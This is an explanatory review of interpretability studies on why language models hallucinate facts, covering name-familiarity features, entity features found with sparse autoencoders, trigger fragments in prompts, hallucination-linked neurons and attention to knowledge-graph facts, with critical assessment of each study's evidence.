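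Reasoning can help a model recall a single fact, even when the question needs no working out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons for this, using models whose reasoning could be turned on and off. One is extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, the model scored 26.2% on a set of short factual questions, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The other is that the model recalls related facts while reasoning, which makes the answer easier to find. When the researchers turned reasoning off and gave the model a short list of the facts it had recalled earlier, it recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

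The second mechanism can also cause errors. If the model invented a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, models do not reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step on everyday questions like the one about the car wash, but this barely changed how well the models' choices tracked the hidden requirement. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the scores changed by between −0.013 and +0.009. The models were already running at their default reasoning settings, so this shows only that the extra instruction did not help. When the researchers told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable, it began to apply requirements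 that did not exist, and its score fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

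## A known author and the wrong paper: what is seen inside the model

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence.

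Anthropic researchers published an explanation in March 2025, based on activity inside the model. Most of the evidence on the earlier cases comes from models' answers to questions or from changes to training data. Hu and colleagues drew a diagram of the competition between two scientists inside a model, but they call it a conceptual interpretation, not an observation. The Anthropic team trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal calculations. The units of this network, called *features*, tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Michael Jordan. The team then traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

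The researchers found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the chatbot a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When a user asks the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model apologises. Karpathy's name activates some of the familiar-name features, though more weakly than Jordan's does. According to the researchers, this is enough to switch off the refusal even though the model cannot recall any of his papers, so it guesses.

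The refusal appears to come from fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about Batkin's sport, it named pickleball.

This account explains why the model answered, but not why it chose that paper. The researchers suggest that it had learned that Karpathy works on deep learning and picked a famous paper in that field, much as another model may have used Sarita Adve's profession to guess which society elected her. They did not trace that choice. The familiarity check resembles a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because a model that recognizes a name has usually learned something about the person, but may not have learned the particular fact the user wants.

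### Switching the features on and off

To test the explanation, the researchers changed the strength of the features as the model answered. When they boosted the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Boosting them in the question about Batson made it invent a paper, and larger boosts had a larger effect. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Karpathy, the model eventually declined to answer.

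These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between features and errors, because the researchers could produce or prevent a false answer by changing the features while keeping the model's weights and the question the same.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Suppressing the "known answer" features for Jordan only sometimes produced odd replies such as "Hypothetical", and boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to name his sport. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

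It is also hard to tell how common the mechanism is. The team studied one model and a handful of questions, and they chose to present cases where their method had worked. In many others, they could not find a satisfactory explanation. They named the features themselves, partly based on the texts that activated each one, so a feature called "known answer" might respond to something slightly different, such as fame.

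### Familiar names in smaller models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar features in open models, using a larger set of names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They discarded the names in between, which may include many like Karpathy's, about which the model has a little information but not enough.

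The researchers broke down the models' activations with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each of four types of name, they scored every feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names. They then picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types, so that it had to work for songs as well as for players. This method relied less on the researchers' interpretation of features than Anthropic's labelling did. The chosen "unknown" feature responded to misspelt or altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

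To boost a feature, they added its vector d to the model's activations x:

x_new = x + αd

The researchers made the added vector about twice as long as the original activations, a very strong intervention. They then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. The model refused some of them even without intervention, and boosting the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of name. Preventing the model from using that feature greatly reduced refusals. The researchers used ten randomly chosen features as a comparison.

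The refusal rate of almost 100% is less impressive than it looks, since the model should have refused these questions. Boosting the "known" feature is closer to what seems to have happened with Karpathy, and it reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

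Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before chat training, but the features also changed the behaviour of the chat version. This suggests that fine-tuning uses a signal of familiarity that the model acquired in pretraining. That may help explain why abstention training can work, since the model would already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

The features also affected recall. Some *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention, move facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads gave less weight to unknown names, and boosting the "unknown" feature made them give less weight to known names too. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar could therefore have trouble recalling facts it has stored.

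Recognising a name is different from detecting whether an answer is right. Among questions the model had answered, the best single feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That feature also responded to news reports of a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It is a useful warning sign, but it would miss many errors.

### Errors that look like recall

Cheang and colleagues examined what happens inside a model when it answers wrongly about a familiar name. They compared associated errors, which depend heavily on the name in the question, with correct answers and unassociated errors. When a model recalls a fact correctly, its early layers gather information about the name, its middle layers pass this to the end of the question, and its upper layers extract the answer. Associated errors followed much the same path. In unassociated errors, such as giving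 Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person named Brenda Johnston, little information about the name reached the end of the question.

Part of this result follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They put errors in the associated group when the model relied on attention to the name, so that group is bound to show strong attention to it, as they acknowledge. They regard a second test, in which they corrupted the model's representation of the name, as independent support, but the two tests are likely to agree because the name influences the answer mainly through attention.

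Better evidence comes from measurements that weren't used in the sorting. In Llama 3 8B, the activations for names were about as strong in associated errors as in correct answers, but up to 5% weaker in unassociated errors. The researchers also measured how similar the activations at the end of different questions were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. By layer 25, the average similarity was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but 0.5 for unassociated errors. When the model has little information about the person, its activations seem to reflect mostly the wording that the questions share.

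The refusal experiment shows the same overlap in the model's behaviour. After being trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, the model refused questions that had led to associated errors (28%) about as often as questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). This overlap may also explain why linear probes worked less well on invented people as the surname correlation grew stronger.

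The first version of the study, titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), called the two patterns indistinguishable in its abstract. The later version says they largely overlap, which fits the data better, because the best probe still did somewhat better than chance on associated errors.

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues traced errors in Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J to failures at two stages of recall. In some cases, the lower layers held too little information about the subject, which resembles a missing fact. In others, attention heads in the upper layers selected the wrong piece of information. This second failure could produce an answer like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, because the model has linked him to a city where he lived but was not born.

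### Tracing a wrong answer to words in the prompt

Text other than a name can also trigger a hallucination. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, gave GPT-4o the web address of a paper and asked for a summary. The model instead summarised a much more famous paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". The trigger appeared to be a few fragments of the address, including some of its digits. When the researchers kept those fragments and replaced the rest of the prompt with random text, the model still named the Adam paper.

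They call such a set of fragments a *subsequence*. The fragments have to appear in the same order but need not be next to each other. The strength of the association between a subsequence s in the prompt and an output o is

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o | s) / P(o)]

Suppose a model names the Adam paper in 1% of all its answers, but in 20% of its answers to prompts containing certain fragments. The ratio is 20, so Ψ is about 3.0. Li, Li and colleagues used essentially the same ratio in their study of BERT, but for single words in Wikipedia.

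Sun and colleagues then show that, if subsequences are independent, their associations add up:

log P(o | prompt) = Σ Ψ(o, s) + log P(o)

The sum covers every subsequence of the prompt. If the false answer has a much stronger trigger than the true one, the model will be confidently wrong, as the shortcut and overshadowing accounts predict. If neither answer has a strong trigger, the model is close to guessing, as with a missing birthday. The independence assumption is unrealistic because a prompt that contains "New York" always contains "New". Because the framework can describe nearly every cause, it can't show which one produced a given error until someone measures the associations.

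To find the triggers, the researchers made 512 variations of each prompt by replacing some tokens with similar ones, and recorded which original tokens tended to bring back the false answer. They then tested the triggers in new prompts. With triggers half as long as the original prompt, the false answer returned 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the best rival method. In OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

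These averages cover seven kinds of task, including numerical questions and yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, where the same wrong answer can easily recur by chance. In the biography task, which is more relevant to factual recall, the false output recurred 29% of the time in the Llama model and 17.3% in OLMo, while no rival method exceeded 5%. Part of a prompt can therefore reproduce some factual errors by itself, but it usually did not.

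The researchers also searched OLMo's training text to calculate what share of the documents containing a trigger also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger brought back the error. That is a stronger link to training data than most studies of shortcuts can offer, but the comparison doesn't adjust for how common an output is in general, as the formula for Ψ does. A common word or number will appear in many documents whatever the trigger, and a model may also repeat it easily, so some of the correlation could come from common outputs.

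### Hallucination-related neurons

Features are patterns that researchers extract from a model's activity, whereas neurons are the network's individual units. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts a false answer. They measured how much each neuron contributed while six models answered trivia questions, then trained a classifier with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. They gave the name "H-Neurons" to those with positive weights, which were more active during false answers.

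The classifiers needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand to identify false answers to trivia questions with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and, in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about things that do not exist. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on those questions was 43%, which is below chance. The neurons were still predictive in the models before chat training, so they probably develop in pretraining.

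Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give in to a user's doubts and obey harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance and suggest that hallucination is one form of it. On that view, a model may make up an answer because the user seems to want one. But none of the four tests used ordinary factual questions, so they don't show that the neurons cause factual errors. One of them also scores following an altered passage as a failure, while NQ-Swap, which was used to test CoDA, scores it as a success.

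Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. Detection worked again, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma on trivia. They kept only questions that the model got right or wrong in all ten attempts, which made the task easier.

They also tested the effect on factual answers directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

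| Model and questions | Unchanged | Neurons switched off | Neurons doubled | Random neurons altered instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues interpret the statistically significant drops in accuracy as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But the effect is small, and switching the neurons off made both models less accurate, the opposite of what would be expected if they caused hallucination. One possible reason is that the researchers selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that were more active during correct answers. In MedGemma, altering random neurons changed accuracy more than switching off the selected ones did.

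Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had activity closely correlated with that of neurons outside the selection, and no neuron was selected in all three sets. When neurons carry similar information, this kind of classifier picks one more or less arbitrarily. The selected neurons are useful for predicting errors, but they are weak evidence that hallucination has a specific location in the network.

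### Attention to the right row of a table

In the last study, the model's input includes the answer. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, put 5,000 questions about films to Llama 2 7B, along with facts from a knowledge graph as text, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". An error here is a faithfulness hallucination, and also a factual one if the supplied facts are true.

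Researchers propose that the model puts too much attention on the facts that link the question most directly to an answer, and too little on the information around them. Their first score is the share of attention on these "core" facts minus the share on everything else. Their second score measures grounding by how closely the model's activations resemble its representation of the nearest relevant fact.

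Wrong answers had slightly higher shortcut scores and lower grounding scores. Both differences were statistically significant, but the correlations with correctness were only −0.05 and 0.15, so shortcut scores account for about 0.2% of the variation in correctness and grounding scores for about 2%.

The researchers also divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the shortcut and grounding scores were each above or below their medians. The model was wrong 5.0% of the time when the shortcut score was low and grounding was high. When grounding was low, the error rate was 22.2% with a low shortcut score and 10.9% with a high one, so more of the supposed shortcut attention went with about half as many errors.

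This is less surprising given that Li and colleagues chose as core facts those on the shortest path in the graph between the subject of the question and the correct answer. For a question about when *Conspiracy* came out, that path is the single fact that gives the year. The model should attend to that fact, so the score doesn't really measure a shortcut.

The researchers report that weak grounding consistently accompanied errors when they moved on to tables and to questions that require several linked facts, while the role of attention varied with the task. They take weak grounding as a sign that the model is relying on its parametric knowledge. Unlike the Anthropic team, which changed the activations of the features for Karpathy's name, they did not change the model's activations to test whether better grounding would prevent the errors.
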